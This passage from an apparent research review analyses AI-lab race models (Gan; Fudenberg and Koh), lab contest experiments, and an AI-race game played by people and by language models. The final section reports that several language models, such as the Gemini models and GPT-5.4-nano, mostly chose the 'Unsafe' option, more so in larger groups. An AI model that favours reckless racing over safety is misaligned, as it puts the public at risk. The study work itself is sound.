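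Gan also removes the causes one at a time. Without the contest, labs would spend 0.33 percent of their compute on research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If the contest remained but labs counted all the hazard from their own research, they would spend 3.1 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent. A common rule would reduce spending to 0.06 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent, and would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months. The contest explains 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if it is removed second. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that counts a third of its hazard behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large.

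### Two labs, three labs, five labs

The next table keeps $\kappa$, the prize and each lab's business value fixed while the number of labs changes.

| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on research | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Gan fitted the model to the row for three labs, so that row is an input. In the last two rows, labs are at the ceiling and devote nothing to customers. A real lab could hardly do this, because it needs revenue to pay for its chips. Gan's payoff leaves that revenue out, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

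In Gan's model, each lab's effort rises as more labs enter, whereas in the textbook share contest it falls. This is largely because the model assumes that each lab carries one $N$th of a fixed industry hazard. When a fourth lab joins, each existing system becomes a quarter less dangerous at the same speed, so its owner risks less by racing. Gan uses this assumption to separate the labs' incentives from the physical effect of having more systems.

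The more natural assumption for separate systems is that each one stays as dangerous as before. Gan solves this case too, with each system's hazard fixed at its level in the three-lab race. The hurdle becomes

$$V = 3r + 3\kappa\,\frac{N-1}{N+\ell N^2}$$

where $\ell = B/\Pi$ is the loss ratio, which is one third in the calibration. (Gan writes the formula in terms of $\Pi$ and $B$.) The fraction, multiplied by $\alpha$, is the total hazard in the static calculation for the least-safe rule, and at this loss ratio it is largest with three labs.

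Gan reports that research shares can now fall as labs enter, while total risk rises in every case from one lab to five. Solving the model with the published inputs gives approximate figures:

| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 35% | 56% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 35% | 87% |

Each lab faces the same hurdle and does the same amount of research whether there are two labs or five, but five systems carry two and a half times the hazard of two. Going from four labs to five leaves total research about the same but still raises the risk. To keep the risk at 75 percent with five labs, each would have to cut its research below 14 percent of compute.

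### How far the results depend on the inputs

The outcome is very sensitive to $\kappa$. At half the fitted value, three labs use 8 percent of their compute for research and the risk is 49 percent. At twice the fitted value, they reach the 95 percent ceiling and the risk is 81 percent. Nobody has measured $\kappa$. Even if observers knew exactly how fast labs were racing, they could infer only the product of $\kappa$ and $\pi$ from Gan's condition, so they couldn't distinguish a large prize that depends weakly on speed from a small one that depends on it strongly.

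The assumed 75 percent risk at full speed matters just as much. Gan reruns the model with a 25 percent risk, refitting it so that three labs still spend half their compute on research. The value of a month at that speed drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent, and a common rule would lower the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest's share of that reduction, averaged over the two orders of removal, falls from 65 to 44 percent. By the first formula, the hurdle still rises with the number of labs, from about 1.1 percent a month with two to 1.7 with three and nearly 2.3 with four.

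The calibration fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because impatience and ignored hazard alone would then push labs past the 50 percent share, even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though the risk for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an estimate that allows for slower paths. Someone who accepts the survey figures even for a full-speed takeoff cannot use this calibration and should put more weight on impatience than on rivalry.

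The fit also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because the danger is then so concentrated that hurrying through it reduces exposure considerably. With $\kappa$ at its original value, labs race at the ceiling if the full-speed takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months and spend 33 percent on research if it lasts 36 months.

The productivity of safety research is also uncertain. If the research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a deadline for reaching the next stage only by assuming some minimum productivity, because the ceiling requires a certain stock of safety knowledge before the deadline.

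Better safety work also prompts labs to speed up. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, research rises from 50 to 75 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share brings the risk to 4 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord includes safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

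### One lab's restraint, and shared findings

If one of the three labs slows to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point drop is about a quarter of the drop the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

When one lab slows down only slightly, its rivals' response depends on the number of labs, $N$. Near a symmetric equilibrium, they slow down too if $\Pi/B$ is greater than $N(N-2)$ and speed up if it is less. If the prize is three times a lab's business value, a single rival would also slow down, two rivals would not react, and three or more would have reason to speed up. A modest voluntary slowdown is therefore more likely to backfire when there are more labs.

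Gan finds one arrangement in which the number of labs has no effect. If every lab publishes its capability findings at once, all of them work from the same frontier, so no lab can get ahead and the contest ends. One lab's research also changes every lab's finishing date and the shared hazard in the same proportion, so the lab no longer ignores part of the harm. The hurdle is then $r$ for any $N$, the same as under a common rule.

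This is a benchmark more than a proposal. A lab that delays a release by three months gets a three-month lead, and labs could keep their best work private. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, would also read the findings.

### When two firms stop

In Gan's model, each lab chooses its speed once and doesn't react to its rivals. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that observe each other. Both advance at the same speed, and each decides only when to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm and comes from going further into unknown territory, so it ends when both firms have stopped. A disaster before then ends both firms' profits.

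In their leading example, firm $i$ at technology level $x_i$ earns a share $e^{\gamma x_i}/(e^{\gamma x_1}+e^{\gamma x_2})$ of a prize that itself grows at rate $b$ with the firm's own technology. When the firms are level, a small step forward raises a firm's profit at the rate $b$ through better technology and $\gamma/2$ through a larger share. It also risks all future profit at the hazard rate $\lambda$. The step stops paying once

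$$b + \frac{\gamma}{2} \le \lambda$$

Neither firm goes past the level at which this first holds. Suppose both have reached it. If one stops, the other sees this at once and stops too, because it would be worse off continuing alone. Either firm can therefore stop first without being left behind.

There is also a lower bound, which is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. The last firm to stop has a rival that is no further along than itself, and its incentive to continue is weakest when that rival is still at the start. Fudenberg and Koh prove that either both firms stop at the upper bound, or one stops before the other and neither reaches it.

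Perfect observation guarantees that the race ends, but it can end very late. With one set of inputs ($b = 0.3$, $\gamma = 1$, and a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4), the lower bound is 1.9 units of development and the upper bound is 3.5. The chance of disaster is 44 percent if development ends at the lower bound and 78 percent if it ends at the upper.

### The stopping point with more firms

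Fudenberg and Koh remark that the argument for the upper bound extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the remaining ones will see it, and so on down to the last. They don't work out how the bound moves with the number of firms, but for a share contest the calculation is short. With $n$ level firms, a step forward raises a firm's share at the proportional rate $\gamma(n-1)/n$, so the condition becomes

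$$b + \gamma\,\frac{n-1}{n} \le \lambda$$

With the same inputs as before, a lone firm stops when $b \le \lambda$, because it has no share to win.

| Firms | Hazard rate at which firms stop | Upper bound on development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 3.9 | 85% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 4.3 | 89% |
| 10 | 1.20 | 4.5 | 92% |

The bound moves outward as firms enter, and the second firm has a far larger effect than all later ones. But in Polborn's model, an extra rival makes firms more cautious. Both models are share contests in which the most advanced firm determines the danger, so the difference must come from the losses a disaster causes.

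A lead that raises a firm's market share from 50 to 62 percent against one equal rival would raise it from 10 to 15.5 percent against nine. The second gain is smaller in percentage points but larger relative to the firm's original share, at 55 percent instead of 25. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can lose only their profit, so the proportional gain is what matters to them, whereas Polborn's firms mostly fear for their survival.

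In a simpler version, firms divide a fixed prize in proportion to $x^\alpha$ and the hazard rate is constant. The total hazard at which level firms are content to stop is then $\alpha(n-1)/n$, which exactly matches the static result under the least-safe rule with a loss ratio of 0. If each firm also receives a benefit worth $\ell$ times the prize for as long as there is no disaster, the total matches the static result with a loss ratio of $\ell$. With a high loss ratio, entry therefore makes level firms stop sooner, even in a race that unfolds over time.

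The last step goes beyond what Fudenberg and Koh prove. Their upper bound requires that a rival's progress never reduce a firm's proportional gain from advancing. With three firms and $\alpha = 1$, this condition fails when the firms are level and the loss ratio is above one third. The static formula still gives the point where they would be content to stop together, but they might not all stop by then.

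Two of Fudenberg and Koh's extensions make entry look worse. In the first, every active firm adds to the hazard. After the others have stopped, the last firm faces only the hazard from a single active firm. The upper bound depends only on that hazard, so the extra danger from additional active firms does not tighten it.

In the second, danger persists after development stops, as it might if companies kept dangerous systems in use. Stopping then protects a firm only from further increases in danger. Firms stop when the proportional gain from another step falls to $\lambda'/(r+\lambda)$, where $r$ is the discount rate, $\lambda$ is the hazard and $\lambda'$ is the rate at which the hazard is growing. A severe hazard that is no longer growing would therefore not make them stop.

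### Slow detection and distrust

The guarantee that firms stop also depends on each firm seeing when the other stops. If detection takes time, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. When detection is fast, firms may still overshoot the upper bound because each wants the other to stop first, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

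Detection delays cause ruin by themselves only when they are very long. In the numerical example, with time measured in years, racing forever is an equilibrium only when the average detection delay is at least 15 years. If the race never stopped, disaster would come after one year on average.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. In the same example with an average delay of two years, every equilibrium ends in disaster if a firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, racing forever is no longer certain in any equilibrium, and its probability falls as trust grows.

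Moderately faster detection can even make matters worse. At a trust level of about 8 percent, two rational firms can agree to stop together as long as news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive on average. If news arrives faster, each prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months.

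These thresholds are for two firms, but trust would probably be harder in a larger group. If one unstoppable rival is enough to sustain the danger, a firm needs all its rivals to be rational. A firm that is 90 percent sure that each rival is rational, independently of the others, is 66 percent sure that four rivals are all rational and 39 percent sure that nine are.

### Firms that can pause and resume

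The July 2026 results rest on the assumption that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, released in September. In their model, two firms choose their development speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a constant fraction $g$ of the maximum development speed. A disaster can occur only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle.

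The outcome depends on the hazard of racing ahead, expressed as a single effective rate. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate $a$ and its rival's progress lowers it at rate $c$. If the effective hazard is below $(1-g)(a-c)$, the firms can't sustain a safe pace starting from level positions. If it is above $(1-g)a$, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but a pacing strategy is. Between the two values, both are equilibria. With $a = 2$, $c = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, that range runs from 0.5 to 1.

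In the July model, two rational firms with a finite upper bound were certain to stop by that bound if they could see each other. In the September paper, firms can pause and resume, and they may race forever even with perfect observation, although both would be better off keeping pace with safety research.

Fudenberg and Koh's model also has only two firms, so it doesn't change the result about entry, but its logic suggests what would happen with more. In the model, if racing is a credible threat, firms can sustain a safe pace exactly when each prefers joint pacing to joint racing. If $n$ equal firms split a market, both payoffs shrink by the same factor, so $n$ cancels out of the comparison. Adding a firm therefore wouldn't affect whether pacing can last, as long as every firm can see a breach immediately and respond.

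The cancellation fails if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and releasing it, during which a firm can build a lead unseen. In the middle range, if the hazard also stays below $(1-g)a$ however far ahead the leader gets, pacing survives only when the delay is short enough. A hidden lead that raises profit by 25 percent against one rival raises it by 55 percent against nine, so a larger group of developers would need to reveal its unreleased systems sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies as one way to do that.

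## Laboratory contests that vary the number of players and the prize rule

The models in the preceding sections assume that firms choose what an equilibrium requires. Economists can rarely test this with data from real companies, because outsiders don't know what a market is worth to each firm, and new rivals tend to arrive when that value changes. In a laboratory, economists can fix the prize and change only the number of players.

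Most of these experiments use lottery contests. *Learning and dropout in contests* (Fallucchi, Niederreiter and Riccaboni, 2021) varied the number of players in share contests as well, so it is the closest laboratory test of the effect of entry when rivals divide a market.

### Three players or five

Fallucchi and colleagues put 140 students at the University of Nottingham into groups of three or five that stayed together for 60 periods. In each period, every student received 1,000 points, could spend any number of them on contest tokens at one point each, and kept the rest. Half of the groups competed for a prize of 1,000 points in a share contest, and the other half in a lottery contest. After each period, students saw their own earnings and how much the rest of their group had spent in total.

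Under either prize rule, equilibrium spending is 222 points per player in groups of three and 160 in groups of five, for group totals of 667 and 800. Going from three players to five should cut individual spending by 28 percent and raise the total by 20 percent.

In the share contests, students overspent at first, but their spending soon fell to about the predicted level and stayed there. Groups of five spent significantly more in total than groups of three in both halves of the experiment. Since both totals ended up near the predicted levels, the average student must have spent less in the larger groups, as predicted.

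In the lottery contests, by contrast, total spending did not differ significantly between groups of three and groups of five, either over the whole experiment or in either half of it. The larger groups again spent more at the start, and groups of both sizes began well above the prediction. In later periods, groups of five tended to spend less in total than groups of three, and sometimes less than the equilibrium amount.

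The lottery contests showed no significant difference, but a real increase of 20 percent could easily have gone undetected, because there were only ten groups of three and eight groups of five, and players varied widely in how much they spent. The share contests had the same number of groups but still showed a clear increase.

### Losing streaks and dropouts

Students who spent nothing account for much of the fall in lottery spending. Spending nothing is sensible when the other players together spend more than the prize is worth. Fallucchi and colleagues therefore counted a zero as a "dropout" only if the student would have done better by spending something, assuming rivals spent the same as in the previous period. The table shows dropouts as a percentage of all choices.

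| Prize rule | Three players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| Share contest | 1% | 8% |
| Lottery contest | 11% | 21% |

Dropouts became more common over time in the five-player lottery, but not in the three-player one. Late in the experiment, up to 40 percent of choices in the five-player lottery were zeros of either kind. Few students dropped out permanently, but 14 of the 40 spent nothing in more than half of the periods after their first zero.

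Fallucchi and colleagues attribute this to how people learn. They fitted a model in which players judge each choice by its past results, and estimated how much weight players gave to what other choices would have earned. At a weight of 0, players consider only what they actually earned, so they repeat choices that paid off and abandon those that didn't. At a weight of 1, they give what other choices would have earned as much weight as what they actually earned. The estimates were between 0.59 and 0.67 in the share contests. In the first half of the lottery contests, they were only 0.02 with three players and 0.13 with five.

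In a share contest, a player's own earnings are a good guide to whether a choice was wise. A student who spends the equilibrium amount of 160 while the other four spend 640 in total always gets 200 back. In the lottery, the same choice brings 1,000 one time in five and nothing otherwise. After several losses, someone who judges by results will conclude that spending 160 is a mistake.

Players lose more often in larger groups. If everyone spends the same, a player's chance of losing five times in a row is 13 percent in a group of three and 33 percent in a group of five. Fallucchi and colleagues found that students cut their spending as their losses accumulated, and that the effect was stronger in groups of five.

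Masiliūnas (2023), in *Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information*, identifies two sources of noise that slow this kind of learning, which are changes in rivals' choices and the role of chance in determining the payoff. Dividing the prize removes chance, but rivals' choices still change, so a firm in a share contest may misjudge a budget because its rivals spent unusually heavily that year.

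Fallucchi and colleagues also found the link between group size and spending nothing in data they collected from seven earlier experiments with lottery contests. Players spent nothing in about 4 percent of their choices in two-player contests and in 12 percent in four-player contests. The percentage grew over time only in the four-player contests.

### Shorter lottery contests with two to nine players

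Shorter experiments on the lottery contest have produced different results. Lim, Matros and Turocy (2013), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, had students in Pittsburgh compete in groups of two, four or nine for a prize of 1,000 tokens, worth $10. In each of ten rounds, each student had 1,200 tokens to spend and faced new rivals.

In Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam's *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests* (2021), 180 students at the University of East Anglia played 25 rounds in groups of two or three, with a prize of 180 tokens. Some groups stayed together throughout, and others changed every round. The table gives average spending in both experiments as a percentage of the prize.

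| Experiment | Players | Predicted per player | Observed per player | Predicted total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, new rivals | 2 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 50 | 66 |
| Lim and colleagues, new rivals | 4 | 18.8 | 30.0 | 75 | 120 |
| Lim and colleagues, new rivals | 9 | 9.9 | 32.6 | 89 | 293 |
| Baik and colleagues, new rivals | 2 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 50 | 65 |
| Baik and colleagues, new rivals | 3 | 22.2 | 31.4 | 67 | 94 |
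| Baik and colleagues, same rivals | 2 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 50 | 60 |
| Baik and colleagues, same rivals | 3 | 22.2 | 33.1 | 67 | 99 |

The average player spent 30 to 33 percent of the prize in every row, regardless of the number of rivals. Total spending therefore grew almost in proportion to the number of players, much faster than the theory predicts. Groups of nine spent nearly three times the prize's value, so a player facing eight rivals who spent that much would have done best to spend nothing.

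Lim and colleagues ran only three sessions for each group size, and the session averages with nine players ranged from 251 to 380 tokens, so the experiment could not have detected a small effect of group size on individual spending. But the theory predicts a large drop, from 250 tokens with two players to 99 with nine, and every nine-player session averaged more than twice that 99.

In larger groups, more students spent little or nothing and more spent very large amounts, which roughly canceled out in the average. Students in larger groups were also worse at correcting their mistakes. When students in pairs changed their spending, they moved toward the best reply to their rival's last choice 65 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent in groups of nine, which is no better than chance.

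Baik and colleagues found that pairs that stayed together spent less than pairs that changed every round, 53.9 tokens each compared with 58.9. In groups of three, staying together made no significant difference. A player with a single, permanent rival can match that rival's bids, high or low, but in a group of three, retaliation against one rival also hurts the other. AI developers face much the same rivals year after year, so a third firm might end some mutual restraint between two incumbents. The restraint in the experiment was modest, though, since even the permanent pairs spent 20 percent more than the equilibrium amount.

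### Why short and long experiments disagree

Extra players raised total spending sharply in the short lottery experiments, but not significantly in the 60-period experiment. The most likely reason is that players take time to become discouraged. In ten rounds of a nine-player lottery, the average player wins about once, so players have little opportunity to learn that high spending is unprofitable.

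The shorter experiments show signs of the same decline. In the data from Lim and colleagues, only groups of nine showed evidence of falling spending, from about 345 tokens per player in the first round to 307 in the tenth. At that pace, spending would have taken about 50 more rounds to reach the predicted 99 tokens. Baik and colleagues found that bids fell over 25 rounds in groups of three but not in pairs, after allowing for each player's earlier bids and results.

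Besides being longer, the 60-period experiment kept groups together and compared three players with five, while Lim and colleagues changed the groups every round and tested up to nine players. Baik and colleagues found that keeping groups of three together made little difference, so the change of rivals is a less likely explanation than the length. But none of these experiments ran groups of nine for 60 periods, so it is unknown whether their total would eventually have fallen to that of smaller groups.

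Results differ again when people play a contest only once. In a 2003 experiment described by Lim and colleagues, Lisa Anderson and Sarah Stafford gave each participant six scenarios with different numbers of players and different costs, then played out one of them. The groups had two, three, four, five or ten players, according to Baik and colleagues. Participants generally spent less when they had more rivals, as the theory predicts, but they spent more per person in five-player contests than in contests with two or four players.

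Lim and colleagues suggest that the design prompted this response. Someone who sees a two-player scenario next to a ten-player one will probably think the number of rivals should matter, whereas a student who plays only in groups of nine has no other group size to compare. A firm that watches its industry grow from two competitors to five can make a similar comparison, so firms may respond to entry more than the flat spending in the Pittsburgh experiment suggests.

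### Dividing the prize between two sides

Other experiments keep the number of contestants at two and change only the prize rule. Cason and colleagues (2020) tested their predictions for the three contest types on 144 students, who each played 20 rounds of each type against changing opponents. The table shows average effort when performance had low and high noise.

| Contest type | Predicted, low noise | Observed, low noise | Predicted, high noise | Observed, high noise |
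|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 34.6 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 42.4 |
| Lottery | 34.6 | 51.3 | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| Best performer wins | 70.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

Students competed hardest when the best performer won outright, and less hard in the share contest than in the lottery. Costs rose with the square of effort, so moderate extra effort was expensive. In equilibrium, each player in a low-noise share or lottery contest would have spent 12 of the 100 francs at stake, but the average payoffs imply that students spent about 23 in the share contest and 30 in the lottery.

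The share contest thus did not settle near equilibrium here, although it had in the 60-period experiment. The noise may be part of the reason, because it made it harder for players to judge from their share whether an effort level had been worth its cost. The students also had fewer rounds to learn in. Real companies face a lot of this kind of noise, since two firms with the same budget can produce models of very different quality.

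What players know about one another can also change which prize rule leads to more overspending. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, compared share and lottery contests with different kinds of feedback. When students saw only their own results, spending in the share contest ended close to equilibrium, while spending in the lottery stayed high. When they had full feedback about the other players, spending ended about 20 percent above equilibrium in the share contest and 13 percent above it in the lottery.

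The data suggest that students in the share contest copied one another. As long as total spending is below the value of the prize, every token in a share contest earns the same profit, so the biggest spender earns the most. Players who imitate the most successful player will therefore spend more and more. AI companies may also be tempted to imitate their most successful rivals, because they report revenue growth and announce huge investments in public.

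*Overbidding in contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025) reports an online experiment with 222 participants. In each contest, two teams of three competed for 20 rounds. Each member decided separately how much to contribute, and the team split its winnings equally. In equilibrium, each team would have contributed 250 tokens, but teams contributed an average of 1,371 in the lottery and 1,466 in the share contest.

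The difference between the prize rules arose mainly in the first five rounds. It was statistically significant, but each figure comes from only eight pairs of teams, and a pair's choices in successive rounds are not independent. The difference also reversed when the screen suggested a contribution of one token, with teams contributing 1,176 tokens in the share contest and 1,681 in the lottery. A share contest may well lead to less spending than a lottery, but the evidence is mixed, and people often spend far more than the theory predicts under both rules.

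### When players choose whether to enter

Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, let players choose whether to compete, whereas the experimenter set the number of competitors in the experiments described so far. In each round, each of six students could enter a lottery contest for 120 points or stay out for a fixed payment. The payment was 6 points for some groups and 48 for others, and only some entrants learned how many rivals they had before choosing how much to invest. The table gives averages for rounds 26 to 40, when entry had settled.

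| Payment for staying out | Entrants know the number | Predicted entrants | Actual entrants | Investment per entrant | Total investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 4.6 | 3.4 | 35 | 122 |
| 6 | No | 4.6 | 2.9 | 45 | 128 |
| 48 | Yes | 1.4 | 2.2 | 46 | 102 |
| 48 | No | 1.4 | 2.2 | 29 | 62 |

The higher payment kept some players out, but far fewer than predicted. When a player gives up 48 points to enter, two entrants would each lose on average, because each would earn only 30 points in equilibrium. Yet two or more players often entered.

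When entrants didn't know how many rivals they had, the higher payment left fewer entrants and roughly halved total investment, from 128 points to 62. When they did know, the total fell only from 122 to 102, a difference that could be due to chance. The entrants who remained invested heavily when they knew they faced only one or two rivals. In equilibrium, the total would have fallen from 92 to 29 in both cases.

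AI developers generally know who their main competitors are. If they behaved like these students, a licence fee or some other cost of entry would reduce the number of developers without reducing total spending very much. Boosey and colleagues report that Anderson and Stafford, whose experiment also included an entry stage, likewise found that higher fees discouraged entry and that those who entered still overspent.

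The prize rule also affects who enters. In Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, students had five minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers by hand. They could take a fixed 40 cents per correct answer or compete for $20 against three others. In some rounds the best performer took the $20, and in others the four divided it in proportion to their correct answers. Before deciding, students saw how well their rivals had done at the fixed rate.

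Students entered 62 percent of the time when the prize was shared, compared with 41 percent when the best performer took everything. The difference was greatest when one of the rivals was a "superstar", someone who had one of the highest scores in earlier sessions.

| Rivals | Entry, best performer wins | Entry, shared prize |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| Stronger group | 25% | 43% |
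| Group with a superstar | 7% | 51% |

Entrants solved 1,509 problems in total when they shared the prize, 40 percent more than the 1,077 they solved when the best performer won it. The increase came entirely from more people entering. Sharing the prize did not significantly change how well each student performed, and the average entrant solved fewer problems (11.7 instead of 12.7) because sharing attracted weaker competitors without deterring strong ones.

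Students who stayed out of the contest kept working at the fixed rate. With their answers included, the two totals are nearly equal, at 2,580 and 2,517, so the shared prize moved work into the contest more than it created new work. In an AI industry that divides its revenue among many firms, the equivalent would be drawing engineers and chips from other uses, which would raise total effort in the contest even if effort across the whole economy did not rise.

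This experiment suggests that a dominant leader would deter far more challengers from a race with one winner than from a market in which everyone gets a share. It does not show what happens to incumbents when someone enters, because every contest had exactly four contestants and the three rivals were recordings of earlier students, who could not respond to a newcomer.

### From students to firms

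Because the experimenters decided who played under which rules, the differences they found are good evidence of cause and effect. In simple share contests, students who had never seen the equilibrium formula came close to its predictions after some practice. This is encouraging for the theory, because it means firms wouldn't need to solve the model to behave as it predicts, as long as they learn from their results.

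How much students overspend is a poorer guide to how much companies would. Lim and colleagues paid students for one round in ten, at $1 per 100 tokens, so wasting 100 tokens in a round cost a student an average of 10 cents. A company about to waste a billion dollars has more reason to check its calculations, and it can hire people to do so. It may also have shareholders who object to the spending, or executives who want to win for reasons other than profit. Laboratory experiments can't show which of these influences would be stronger.

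Students also received new money every round, whatever they had lost before. A company that loses repeatedly may run out of money, and if it sells its chips and dismisses its researchers, it can't easily return the next year. Firms should therefore drop out less often at first, but more permanently. Fallucchi and colleagues compare the dropouts in their lottery contests to an "industry shakeout", in which many companies leave a young industry while it is still growing.

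Companies also get less practice than the Nottingham students, who made 60 decisions in an hour. A firm that makes one major investment decision a year would need 60 years to make as many. The short experiments may therefore be the better guide to a race with a single winner, and in those experiments an extra contestant clearly raised total spending. The length of the experiment matters less for a share contest, because larger groups spent more in total in both early and late rounds.

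Tokens in these contests cost players money but endangered nobody. The results show how much people spend, and they could be quite different in experiments where players get ahead by taking risks.

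## Experiments in which competitors choose how much risk to take

In the spending experiments, players who wanted to win had to spend money. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, let players get ahead by taking risks instead. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies developing a technology.

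In every round, each player chooses Safe, which moves their company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves it by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Players also earn a little in each round. They get 1 point each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the player who chose Unsafe gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.

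A winner that chose Unsafe can lose everything it earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Tied players face the same risk, but a loser keeps its round earnings however often it chose Unsafe.

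Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each with the lowest cap, 27 with the middle one and 7 with the highest. However, a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe gets only about 5. A small lead is enough to win, so in a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice secures the whole prize, with a setback risk of 10 percent even under the highest cap.

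### The rival's last move, the gap and the level of risk

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time with a cap of 10 percent, 55.8 percent with a cap of 60 percent, and 56.4 percent with a cap of 90 percent. In a comparison planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the two higher caps.

That is far from what their theory predicts. In their model, successful strategies spread by imitation, and when there is little noise, nearly everyone chooses Unsafe at the two lower caps and almost nobody does at the highest. With a cap of 90 percent, the best strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the rival, because a player who stays half a step behind can't suffer a setback.

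The higher rate at the 10 percent cap is statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, the researchers added that version later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two versions. The effect of the cap is not statistically significant in an analysis that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

Players responded more to each other than to the cap. A player who chose Safe in the last round might have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe now. By the estimates in Fernández Domingos and Han's most detailed analysis, that chance rises to about 65 percent if the rival has just chosen Unsafe, and to about 57 percent if the player is a full step behind and both chose Safe in the last round. Raising the cap from 10 to 90 percent would lower it only from 50 to about 45 percent.

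The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who are behind are more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect is barely significant. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates instead suggest that players who are ahead are somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be partly because people who like Unsafe tend to be ahead. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, and they caution against reading the associations as cause and effect. The response to the rival's last move is more reliable, since it appears in every version of their main analysis.

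If people react in this way to any one of their rivals, they would have more occasions to do so in a larger group. If each rival independently chooses Unsafe in 20 percent of rounds, a player with four rivals sees at least one Unsafe choice in 59 percent of rounds. But people might ignore one reckless rival among several cautious ones, and an experiment with pairs can't show whether they would.

### Language models in races with up to five companies

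Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and extended it to more companies. The main two-player comparison included seven models. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17 percent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33 percent of Claude Opus 5's and 54 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent, and the human players averaged 56 percent. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest, which was much closer to the theory's predictions than the humans' choices were.

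Only the two small OpenAI models played in larger groups, always against copies of themselves. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe, averaged over the three caps. The two-company figures come from a separate set of races.

| Model | 2 companies | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14.0% | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54.7% | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

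The largest change is in GPT-5.4-nano's figure, which rises from 55 percent with two companies to 84 percent with three. From three to five companies, neither model's figure rises or falls steadily. Pham and colleagues do not attribute any of these changes to group size alone, because the payoffs, the number of opponents to track and the prompt length all changed with it. They also ran only ten races for each combination of model, cap and group size.

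In every round, the companies divide 4 points in proportion to their speed, and each company that chose Safe then pays 1 point. If every company chooses Safe, two companies earn 1 point each per round, while five lose 0.2 each. Switching to Unsafe while the others stay safe raises a company's payoff for the round by 1.4 points with two companies and 1.3 with five, so the incentive to switch is nearly the same. The final prize stays at 100, so an equal share falls from 50 to 20.

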